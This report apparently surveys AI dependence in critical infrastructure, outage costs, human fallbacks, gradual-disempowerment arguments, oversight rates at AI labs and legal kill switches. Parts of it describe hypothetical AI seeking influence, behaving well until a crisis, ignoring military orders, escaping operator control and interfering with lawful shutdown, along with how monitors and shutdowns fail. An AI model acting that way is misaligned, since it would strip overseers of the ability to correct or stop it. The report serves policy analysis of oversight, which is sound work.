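Their recommendations to federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies apply established practice for introducing new technology into critical systems. They stress timing above all, arguing that the current boom in AI investment provides enough money and incentive to pay for resilience, but that once AI is built into critical infrastructure, reversing course or fixing problems will be difficult and "prohibitively costly". Kolasky had separately called, in *From Code to Concrete*, for people to map, harden and stress-test the systems that make AI possible instead of waiting to learn from a failure.

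The comparison with the internet supports the claim that late repairs are expensive, though it does not show when it will be too late. The wholesaler's example gives another reason to expect this, since keeping ten planners requires only their wages, while rebuilding the team later requires recruitment, training and new software, in addition to any losses in the meantime. Some dependence on AI can still be cheap to undo, but to identify those cases, authorities need to know what utilities use AI for.

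On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission, which oversees utilities, ordered electricity, gas and water companies to report every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, describes the order as an audit. The companies must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted standards of AI governance. *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026) adds that the companies must report twice a year and state what kind of model they use. Rory Christian, who chairs the commission, said that AI had already brought some benefits to New Yorkers but that new tools also carry risks.

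A utility could stop most of the known uses of AI without causing a blackout. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, they include predicting outages and electricity use, helping customer service, and analysing drone pictures to decide where to cut back trees. National Grid, one of the state's large utilities, uses a system called GridCARE to find spare capacity for large new customers. Without these tools, inspections would be slower and forecasts worse, but the power would stay on. The commission is worried about what may follow, and lists hallucinations, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness" among the risks. To measure dependence, it would need to know what AI is used for, how long each job could continue without it, and who would do the work.

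Utilities may find the second question hard to answer if they do not know what their AI systems have been doing. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, cites one expert who thinks most utilities could not trace afterwards what information an AI system had used, how it had acted on it and why. This is one person's judgement, not a survey. Wilden also reports that AI results nobody can audit are holding back wider use, so the weakness that makes dependence dangerous may also be slowing the growth of that dependence.

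An article in Utility Dive on network security gives the example of a monitoring system that flags 10,000 events a day and an AI tool that reduces these to 500 alerts for people to investigate. The article says that most utilities today could not reconstruct why the tool dismissed the other 9,500. If each event takes a person three minutes, 500 alerts would occupy about three people for a day, and 10,000 events would occupy about 63. A utility with three analysts that had to switch the tool off would therefore have to ignore most of the events or find 60 more analysts.

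As more public services depend on AI, governments gain reasons to protect it from interruption. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls "continuity of compute" a national security priority because an interruption in a data centre could put vital national functions at risk. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants the government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure, partly to defend it against attacks that could take services offline. Both are concerned with attacks and accidents rather than lawful orders to stop, but some of the same precautions can also hinder a lawful shutdown. In two recent events, for example, backup generators kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection, as Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) note in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*. They doubt that American officials could quickly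 and lawfully cut a rogue system's power.

### What sudden outages have cost

Nobody has yet switched off an AI system that a whole economy depended on, so the best evidence about the damage this would do comes from accidents. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to software that protects Windows computers from attack. Computers that installed it crashed and could not restart normally. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, though many were in airlines, banks and hospitals.

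CrowdStrike had removed the cause within an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand, one at a time. The company reported that about 97 per cent were working again six days after the failure. Delta Air Lines cancelled some 7,000 flights over five days and put its loss at $500 million. Other large American airlines recovered sooner from the same fault, which suggests that how quickly a firm recovered depended heavily on its own systems. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated the direct loss to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. In England, many family doctors went back to paper records and handwritten prescriptions, which were slow but let them keep seeing patients.

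The failure at Amazon's cloud business on 20 October 2025 began in automation that Amazon used to run its network. Programs maintained the list of internet addresses that other software used to reach one of the company's main databases in northern Virginia. One program, running late, replaced a newer version of the list with an old one. Another then deleted the old version as out of date, which left the database with no address. The automation could not correct this, so engineers had to intervene.

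Amazon's engineers restored the addresses in under three hours. But in that time, the systems that start new virtual servers had lost track of the machines they managed, and became overloaded when they all tried to catch up at once. Customers could not start servers normally again until about 14 hours after the first errors. Parametrix estimated the direct loss to American companies at $500 million to $650 million, while another firm, CyberCube, put insured losses between $38 million and $581 million. Amazon then switched off the address automation worldwide until it could fix the fault, presumably because its engineers had another way to maintain the address lists. In the model's terms, *d* was short for that one program but long for many of the companies that relied on the database.

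Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Some officials asked whether AI was responsible. McCoy writes that the available evidence pointed to different causes. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its failure. AI may have contributed indirectly, because organisations are rushing to fix security flaws that it has found, and rushed fixes can cause faults. The director of national intelligence said this was the reason for the National Security Agency's outage.

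These outages are an imperfect guide to a deliberate shutdown. People who plan a shutdown can choose a quiet weekend, warn customers and switch off one region at a time, so a day without the system should do less damage than it would in a sudden outage. But these outages all ended once engineers had repaired the original system. If people switched a system off because it was unsafe, they might have to do without it for months.

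### What it costs to keep a fallback

The surest way to keep the option of switching off a system is to maintain another way of doing its work that does not depend on it. In December 2015 attackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. The companies sent crews to the substations to close the circuit breakers by hand, and restored power within about six hours. They ran parts of the network manually for some time afterwards because the attackers had damaged the control software. A more automated company with fewer field crews might have taken longer to restore power.

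Whether such a fallback is worth its cost depends on who pays. Suppose the wholesaler's ten planners cost €1 million a year. If an auditor finds the fault described above, the planners reduce the expected loss by €12 million, from €20 million to €8 million. That saving alone covers their cost if such a fault turns up more often than once in 12 years. If the software breaks down for a month and nobody can repair it, the planners save €112 million, which justifies their wages even if such a breakdown happens only once a century.

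But shops and shoppers bear much of that loss. If the wholesaler bears only a tenth of it, the planners save the firm €1.2 million when an auditor finds a fault, and they pay for themselves only if that happens in more than four years out of five. A careful firm could therefore dismiss its planners even when the region as a whole would be better off if it kept them. This gives an authority reason to require a fallback or help pay for it. Price's proposed reserve of critical workers is one possibility, and could be cheaper than having every firm keep its own team.

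A fallback that has been written down but never tried may not work. McCoy cites a survey by the Uptime Institute, a data-centre advisory body, in which nearly 40 per cent of organisations had suffered a major outage caused by human error in the previous three years. In 85 per cent of those incidents, staff had not followed the procedure or the procedure was flawed. An experienced employee may have been making up for a missing step for years without telling anyone. McCoy suggests that before a company automates a task, a colleague should watch that employee at work and then test the written instructions on a past case that went wrong.

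Regular rehearsals reveal the same kind of gap later on, and they also measure *d*. A wholesaler that plans one day's deliveries by hand every three months knows roughly how long it would need to take over. Its managers can then decide beforehand how serious a fault must be before they stop the software. Proposed American laws might require developers to cut off access to their models, and McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, similarly advises companies to plan for such a shutdown because it could disrupt their daily work.

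A second supplier can help, but only if its failures are separate from the first one's. Suppose two routing programs each fail on 1 per cent of days. If the failures are independent, both fail on one day in 10,000. But if a tenth of each program's failures come from a cloud service they share, both fail on at least one day in 1,000. Many companies discovered in October 2025 that apparently separate services all relied on Amazon's data centres in Virginia. An authority can limit how much of an industry relies on one supplier, but firms then lose some of the savings of scale and have to maintain and secure two systems instead of one.

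The main objection to keeping the old method in practice is that it was usually worse, so using it does harm. Suppose doctors find eight cancers in every 1,000 screenings with software and seven without it. A hospital that screens 20,000 people a year and turns the software off on one day in twenty, so that its doctors stay in practice, will miss one more cancer a year. The hospital would be accepting a nearly certain harm to that patient to guard against a failure that may never happen. Practice can also cost money, since a grid may burn more fuel when engineers run it by hand.

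For many tasks, people can practise without giving anyone a worse result. The doctors can write down their own finding before they see the software's, and the hospital can then act on both. This takes more of their time, but no patient goes without the software. The wholesaler's planners can draw up routes that no lorry follows and compare them with the software's. This kind of practice does not test how people would handle problems such as an ill driver or a closed road, so a few real rehearsals are still necessary.

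Some tasks have never had a workable manual method. No team of people could balance a power grid second by second, so the fallback for an automated grid controller has to be another machine, preferably a simple one with a fixed rule that engineers can inspect and test. The simple machine may waste fuel or cut off some customers unnecessarily, but only while the better system is off. Otherwise, the only costs are buying, maintaining and testing it.

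## How competition removes people from automated institutions

A firm that wants a human fallback has to pay for it every year, and its rivals may not. Suppose the wholesaler sells €200 million of food a year and its ten planners cost €1 million. A rival without planners can charge half a per cent less and earn the same profit. If the shops choose the cheaper supplier, the wholesaler has to dismiss its planners or lose the business, even though its software has never resisted human intervention. Several writers on AI safety have asked what would happen if this pressure acted on every firm and government at once.

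### Steering by what can be measured

*What failure looks like* (2019), an early account by the American AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, compares two tasks. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can test many messages and keep those that work. Someone helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice can't use this kind of trial and error, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Machine learning can try far more strategies than people can, so it mostly helps with goals that someone can measure soon afterwards.

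People who want something hard to measure therefore give the software a proxy, a number that usually moves with what they want. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 600 of them. If the police prevent 100 burglaries, reports fall by about 60. If they make the reporting form so tedious that a tenth of the 600 give up, reports also fall by 60, at almost no cost. Software that minimises reported burglaries would not rank prevention above the tedious form.

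Christiano expects that people will at first notice such tricks and ban them or improve the proxy. As institutions become more complex, people can no longer work out the corrections, so they give that job to software too. But this software also needs a measurable goal, so it has the same fault. Eventually anyone who attempts a large reform has to work against millions of programs, each pursuing a simple number such as profit. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, because people do get richer for a while.

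The early steps in this account already happen without advanced AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites research by Wu on regulations that rely on a specific test, such as one with a crash-test dummy. Firms without strong internal alignment overwhelmingly worked to pass the test rather than to serve its wider purpose. The later step, in which people can no longer repair the proxies, is a prediction.

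The second part of Christiano's post is about programs that seek influence. Training keeps programs that score well, and one that sought influence would score well because being useful is a good way to gain it. Such programs would behave well until a crisis, such as a war or a cyberattack, from which people could not recover without them. Christiano also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders give an order and their automated forces ignore it. He says he does not know how often training would produce such programs.

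### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a similar outcome in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), but with competition between firms as the main cause. His story goes as follows:

1. Technology companies sell software that recommends more profitable business decisions, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their work.
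2. Companies that automate less fall behind, so the software spreads through almost every industry and replaces even some chief executives.
3. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities trade more and more with one another, because they negotiate faster than companies run by people. Together they can make everything they need. Critch calls this network the production web.
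4. The companies stop waiting for banks run by people and switch to digital currencies, so auditors lose the paper trail.
5. Customers receive plentiful cheap goods, and nobody can persuade a court that the companies harm consumers.
6. People eventually agree that the companies' goals do not serve them, but by then they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them.
7. The companies use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water, until people die out.

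Critch then changes the details, but the ending stays the same because it does not depend on who takes which step. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow faster, so the stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. In the fastest version, automated organisations win over the public with free houses, and the main events take about two years.

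Critch calls competitive pressure a control loop that keeps production on course. He compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them is distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, if one company's board insists that a person approve every contract, customers move to quicker suppliers and total output hardly changes. Persuading or shutting down a single company therefore achieves little. Critch wants to reduce the pressure on all companies, though he says more work is needed to establish how much is tolerable.

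Critics have asked why the shareholders in this story end up with nothing, since software that did what they wanted would pay them, or at least warn them. If it does neither, the cause may be an ordinary fault in each company's software, which engineers could fix without changing the economy.

Competition alone would be slow to eliminate firms that pay their owners. Suppose a firm's growth rate is proportional to the share of profit it reinvests. One firm reinvests everything, and another pays a tenth to its shareholders. By the time the first has grown 100-fold, the second has grown by a factor of 100^0.9, or about 63, while paying its owners an income throughout.

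Waiting for people to make decisions may be a bigger handicap. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes the AI company Anthropic as saying that sessions of its model Claude spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person. If a job takes ten hours and eight of them are spent waiting, doubling the software's speed saves only one hour. Removing the person saves eight and makes the job five times faster. A firm can fill some of the waiting time with other work, so its total output would rise less than fivefold. Even so, a board has more to gain by giving up control than dividends, and owners could go on receiving money long after they had stopped making decisions.

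### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the most detailed version of the argument. Economies, states and cultures have served people as well as they have partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason matters more, which is that these institutions have always needed people to do the work. If AI does the work instead, institutions have less reason to look after people, and people lose much of their power to make them do so.

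People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, and firms produce accordingly. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and that labour has received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. If firms replace workers with AI, wages shrink and consumers have less influence over what firms produce. Besides gaining speed, firms can copy software, whereas they have to train each new employee. They also pay social contributions and follow safety rules for people, and have few equivalent costs for software. The expectation of automation alone can discourage people from learning a trade, which makes automation more necessary.

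Wages may give little warning. In a simplified model in the paper, they rise at first as machines make the remaining workers more productive, then collapse before machines have taken over every task.

States have depended on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence helped make governments more responsive. A state that needs skilled workers has reason to pay for schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has reason to grant political rights. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse an order, and a population can revolt. A state funded by taxes from AI companies and using automated police would have less to fear from refusals or revolts.

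Culture has depended on people to pass it on, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community failed, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems can write, select and spread ideas among themselves, so a harmful idea might survive without a healthy community of believers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a minor early example, "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted its conversations online, the posts became training data, and other companies' models could later imitate it after a few lines of prompting.

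Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably but have little influence over where resources go. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food or land because AI-run firms can outbid them. The two need different evidence, since rising living standards would count against absolute but not relative disempowerment.

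### How the checks fail together

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections people rely on to let one institution correct another, such as a government's regulation of a market, can also spread harm between them. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence law and public opinion. Firms that profit from replacing people with AI would have reason to do the same, and more money to spend on it.

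A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If machines take people's jobs, a government can tax the machines and give everyone an income. But citizens who once paid for the state would then live on payments from it, so leverage would shift from them to the government.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) supports a tax on tokens, the small units of text that language models process. It warns that governments that get most of their revenue from AI may stop caring about their citizens, and therefore recommends introducing the tax early. The tax would fund help for people who lose their jobs, but it would also make the government rely on AI for revenue. A legal right to a share of the money might protect citizens better than payments that each new government could cut.

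Researchers disagree somewhat about where the process would begin. *Memetic Capture* (2026) gives culture the leading role because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. Its main evidence is the effect of social media algorithms on politics and trust. In Critch's and Christiano's accounts, the economy can go wrong first, while most people's values stay the same.

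The premises of the argument differ in how well anyone can test them:

| Premise | What is known |
|---|---|
| States gave people rights partly because they needed them | Historians can test this, and have examples on both sides |
| AI will do nearly all work better or more cheaply than people | A forecast; earlier machines took over narrower tasks |
| Firms that keep people in charge of decisions fall behind | Measurable, but there are few data outside AI companies |
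| Loss of influence in one institution spreads to others | There are historical cases, but no measured rate |
| People could not win their influence back | A prediction that depends on all the others |

Oil states are the usual test of the premise about rights, because their governments depend on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. *Position* exaggerates in claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, since Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich. Their citizens have good public services but little political power, which fits relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment. Norway also has a lot of oil, but it was a democracy before it found any and still taxes its people heavily. Institutions that exist before the money arrives may therefore survive it, which is a reason to settle the rules for AI revenue early.

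### Would owners, voters or customers stop it?

In most of these scenarios, owners and voters would keep their legal rights. Shareholders could still dismiss a board, and citizens could still elect a government that ordered every firm to keep people involved in certain decisions. Such a rule would remove the disadvantage a firm suffers when it alone keeps people involved, at least within one country. In the wholesaler's case, if every supplier had to employ planners, none could undercut the others by dismissing them.

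The value of these rights depends on whether people can tell when to use them. Christiano imagines investors surrounded by advisers who persuade them that their money is having an effect. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) points to a legal difficulty. Corporate law lets owners delegate to managers because managers can respond to unforeseen events, and managers owe duties of loyalty and care when they use their judgement. If software can compute the decisions, those duties matter less. An owner challenging a bad decision might then find no manager whose judgement a court could examine.

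Owners of capital can also lose power while keeping their property. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that English landowners, despite their strong starting position, lost influence to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. The landowners kept much of their land, but the economy grew fastest in other sectors.

Honest AI advisers might warn people in time. In the discussion under *What failure looks like*, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that a world halfway to disaster would be unstable. In his view, people with reasonably trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and undo most of the manipulation, but if they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano had already conceded that the slow phase might look brief to an onlooker, and his median forecast was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

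Shulman's argument is strong where a government can act on the warning, but weaker where each firm already knows that everyone is going too fast and cannot slow down alone. An adviser that told the wholesaler its industry was becoming fragile would be right, but the wholesaler would still lose customers if it rehired its planners. A government could change the rules for everyone, as could a group of large states if they agreed.

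An AI system can weaken a person's control even if it only gives advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models how this could happen, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for signs of it in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. It found a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But users rated the riskier conversations more favourably, so a company that trained its model on user ratings might make the problem worse. The study also relates its results to competition, since a team of people and AI might outperform people working alone even if the team's output reflected the people's values less well.

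Customers are another possible safeguard. A bakery that sells bad bread loses business whether a person or a program manages it, so competition often makes automated firms serve people better. Customers can only exert this pressure over qualities they can judge, and only in proportion to what they can spend. Someone buying bread can taste it, but cannot tell whether the bakery could still operate if its software failed. In the production web, the most important customers are other automated firms, which do not need consumer goods such as bread.

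Competition can even favour human decision-makers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* reports research by Athey and colleagues finding that a firm may do best to let people decide even when AI predicts better. People who have the final say have more reason to look for information the AI lacks, and that information can be worth more than the AI's advantage in prediction. Critch's second step therefore does not hold in every business. It is most plausible where speed matters and software already has nearly all the relevant information.

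Earlier automation did not remove people from the economy. Weaving machines and calculators destroyed some jobs, but people moved to others, and labour's share of American GDP stayed near 60 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues argue that each of those machines did one narrow task, whereas AI may compete with people in almost every kind of thinking, including the kinds that new jobs require. Their argument is a reason to doubt that the pattern will continue, but labour's share of income would have to fall a long way to confirm their forecast.

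### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) makes a different objection, that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their account, firms automate, people lose influence, and firms then automate more, but hardly anyone organises against it. Jedlička considers such a lack of resistance historically unlikely. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI in film and television. Many workers whom AI now threatens are highly skilled and may be better able to organise than the Luddites were.

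He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers, China's government keeps tight control over its companies, and the United States relies more on the market. If people lost influence in one of them, the loss might not spread worldwide.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this, arguing that a country that gave up the benefits of AI might fall behind, which would leave the most powerful economies in the places where people had least influence. They also expect automated surveillance and policing to make revolt harder. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The British government sent soldiers against the Luddites, and enough of the soldiers obeyed to suppress the movement. Human soldiers are therefore a less reliable check on a state than in the theory,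 so replacing them with machines would remove less protection than the theory implies.

Even if resistance does not stop automation, it can change the terms on which firms automate. But Jedlička does not estimate how strong resistance would be, and Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how strong competition would be. Historical evidence supports including both pressures in the model but does not show which would be stronger.

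Critch is among the people most worried about this. In a 2024 post quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, Critch gave a personal estimate of a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually hand control to AI in a way that ended in extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant suspected that people would lose track of millions of AI agents whose combined behaviour nobody had foreseen.

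### How many decisions people still make

The best figures come from AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research collected what Anthropic and OpenAI have published about their own research. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's software. The share of the company's research and development work led by AI rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent by August. "Led" means the AI did most of a task from a general request while people supervised and approved the result.

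People check very little of this activity directly. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week on the company's most-used internal platform, or one or two per thousand. Staff read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, which is at most about one in a million of all transcripts on the platform. At OpenAI, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 records of internal coding agents reached a further review.

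Senior staff at these companies still decide whether to start a large training run or release a model. Pistillo and colleagues think AI may soon make some of these decisions too, and report that the companies expect AI to develop its own successors without human involvement in 2027 or 2028. AI companies do mostly software work, have the newest models before anyone else, and compete unusually hard on speed, so a hospital or a ministry could take much longer to reach the same point.

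Figures for government are scarcer. In Michigan, staff had taken part in 36 per cent of the unemployment fraud findings that the agency later reviewed. Many of the findings involving staff were wrong too, so the number of cases they worked on is a poor measure of how well they controlled the system.

*The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues that no single indicator can capture the shift to AI agents across the wider economy. Separate statistics cover investment, use by firms, robots, electricity for data centres and changes in jobs. Companies invested $252.3 billion in AI in 2024, for example, but that figure does not show whether the AI was making decisions or doing minor tasks such as correcting spelling.

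### How to detect the drift

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for each institution. For the economy, they propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from that of labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI spends without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring the share of widely consumed content that people create and how many people have close relationships with AI. For politics, they suggest tracking the complexity of laws and the role of AI in courts, policy and security. They would also track AI's role in lobbying, which turns economic power into political power.

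These numbers would need careful interpretation, because laws can become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI, and a falling labour share might reflect higher rents or profits. Sienicki and Sienicki add that any assessment of human influence requires judging which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. For example, a country where every citizen votes but software writes the budget could score high or low depending on those judgements.

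*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) includes a questionnaire on how many of a firm's recurring decisions AI recommends or makes. A firm scores 1 if people make all of them, and the maximum of 9 if software fully automates more than 55 per cent and people review only exceptions. An authority could use such a scale to follow an industry over time. But the scale combines the number of automated decisions with the kind of supervision they receive, so a firm where AI recommends 80 per cent of decisions and a person approves each one fits none of the categories.

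Pistillo and colleagues propose testing the supervision itself. A company could plant known faults in its AI agents' work and count how many get past both the monitoring software and the staff. American airport authorities already test baggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto the scanners' screens. The company could also time its responses. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

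Response times can also show when reviewers have too much to do. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and staff kept reading 50 a week, they would need almost two years to read them all. They would presumably work faster in an emergency, but a company that has never practised for one does not know how much faster.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting bad proposals among the decisions a company reserves for people and counting how many the staff reject. The count could give a warning even though nobody knows what share of automated decisions is too high. If staff rejected eight out of ten planted proposals one year and three out of ten the next, their approval would be turning into a formality, even though a person still signed every decision.

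## Who has the authority and the means to order a stop

Stopping an automated system takes both the legal right to order the stop and a working means of carrying it out, and different people often hold these. A minister may have power over a company but no access to its servers. An engineer at the data centre can turn the servers off, but a minister's worry alone doesn't give the engineer the right to do so.

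### Switches from the software to the power supply

Politicians in the United States and Britain debated in 2026 whether to require a "kill switch" for AI. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes possible switches at many levels rather than a single button. They range from chips and buildings to the software through which an AI acts. Each switch has an "intervention owner", whoever is technically able to carry out an order, which might not be the company that developed or owns the AI.

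Suppose the food wholesaler's delivery program uses another company's language model, which runs on rented servers in a data centre. If the program starts sending lorries to the wrong towns, people could stop it at any of five levels:

| Level | Who holds the switch | Narrow use | Broad use, and what else it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The wholesaler | Block the program's orders for one depot | Turn off the program, and with it all the firm's automated planning |
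| Model | The model's developer | Suspend the wholesaler's account | Withdraw the model from every customer |
| Cloud service | The company renting out the servers | Suspend one server or block one network address | Close a region, including many unrelated businesses |
| Data centre | The building's operator | Disconnect one chip or rack | Shut down the building and all its tenants |
| Electricity supply | The utility or grid operator | Disconnect one building | Disconnect a substation, including nearby homes |

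The wholesaler can stop orders for a single depot without asking anyone, whereas even the utility's narrowest action cuts power to every tenant in the building. Colgan and colleagues list six responses to an AI that has escaped control, and put cutting the power last because it is the least precise and the most costly. Fifth is ordering telecommunications companies to disconnect a site, which would require many private firms to act under legal powers that are untested, unsuitable or both.

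A developer can withdraw a model only from computers it controls. If the wholesaler had downloaded the model and was running it on its own machines, officials would have to deal with the wholesaler.

The best switch also depends on the fault. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that blocking an account or a network address may be enough to stop a criminal from misusing a commercial model, while an AI agent running outside its intended environment without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once. Before giving an order, officials have to find out where the trouble comes from, which measures would stop it with the least disruption, who controls them and how to reach those people. They also need a way to check that the order has worked. Many authorities today could not identify the source of the trouble. New York's utility commission, for instance, began asking companies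 where they use AI only in September 2026.

### An order that reached too many people

In June 2026, the US government intervened at the model level. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The government feared that people could use Mythos to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems.

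Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a law firm's article published by the British industry association NEPIC, reports that British customers lost access without warning, and that running the models in a British data centre would not have protected them, because a company can shut down its service there remotely. Anthropic's standard terms allow it to suspend a service that the law prohibits, and exclude liability for customers' resulting losses.

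The government could act quickly because it used an existing export-control law and only had to write to one American company. But an operator can cut off a particular group of users only if it can identify them. To obey a narrow order, Anthropic would have needed to check users' nationality beforehand.

### What chemical plants do differently

Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches with the emergency shutdown systems of refineries and chemical plants, which engineers have standardised over decades. Suppose a reactor normally runs at 150°C and becomes dangerous above 200°C. An ordinary controller holds it at 150°C. A second system, with its own thermometer, simple logic and valve, cuts off the heat at 180°C without waiting for anyone to decide. Engineers usually choose a valve that a spring closes when the power fails, so most faults in the safety system leave the reactor safe.

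Without the separation, a fault in the controller, such as a broken thermometer, would also disable the protection. But a separate system can fail unnoticed, since it does nothing on most days. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005, the gauge on a petrol tank stuck while the tank was filling. An independent switch should have stopped the flow when the tank was full, but it failed because staff had not fitted a padlock that held its test lever in the working position. The petrol overflowed and exploded, injuring 43 people.

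Plants therefore test their shutdown systems on a schedule. If hidden faults occur at a rate λ per year and engineers test every *T* years, the average chance that the system is broken when someone needs it is roughly

λ*T* / 2

because a fault lies undiscovered for half the interval on average. With one hidden fault every 50 years (λ = 0.02), yearly tests give a 1 per cent chance of failure. Testing only every ten years raises it to nearly 10 per cent.

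AI services mostly lack these properties. They have no single, agreed measurement that shows danger and can trigger an automatic stop, as temperature does in a reactor and price does in a trading halt. The developer's monitoring and stop commands may depend on the same network and staff accounts as the service. Stopping the service may be unsafe for customers who have no fallback. There is no settled engineering standard for how often developers should test a shutdown or what probability of failure is acceptable.

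Testing would be the easiest of these to copy. A developer could withdraw a model from a few willing customers every three months, time the withdrawal, and ask the customers what stopped working.

### Why officials could not quickly cut the power

Colgan and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut off the electricity to an AI that had escaped its operator's control. They were considering a moderately dangerous AI on hardware that officials could identify. They concede that people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation.

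The obstacles come partly from the purpose of electricity law. A utility can normally disconnect a customer for reasons such as unpaid bills or dangerous wiring. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules do not provide for disconnecting an industrial site quickly, or for disconnecting a building because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away.

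If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. American judges can sometimes issue a temporary order within a day, but officials would first need to gather evidence, identify the right company and show which law applied. They might also struggle to find where the model was running, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run one are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could train one.

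Even a lawful disconnection might not stop the computers, because data centres have backup generators. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup power, suddenly cutting demand on the grid by about 1,500 megawatts. The computers kept running, while the grid's operators had to lower the voltage. If a judge takes three days to order a utility to disconnect a data centre, and the data centre has enough fuel for two days, the servers will run for five days in total, or longer if someone delivers more diesel. Officials could avoid the last two days by asking the judge to order the data centre's operator to shut down the generators as well.

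Colgan and colleagues exclude ordinary system failures because officials can order the systems' owners to act. Most programs in an automated economy have such an owner. Stopping a utility's faulty grid software or a bank's faulty credit model would rarely require cutting off a data centre, so the damage from stopping the software or model is likely to be a bigger obstacle than electricity law.

### Proposals for compulsory switches

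The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced on 23 July. It would apply to commercial AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to suspend individual users, stop a model from producing output, and shut it down.

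The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these switches after an incident, having consulted the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. An incident could be unintended conduct by the AI that killed at least ten people or did $100 million of damage. It could also be interference with a lawful shutdown, or the AI pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Read literally, this last definition would include a shopping agent that bought something when its user had only asked for a price. However, the bill requires any order to be proportionate to the incident.

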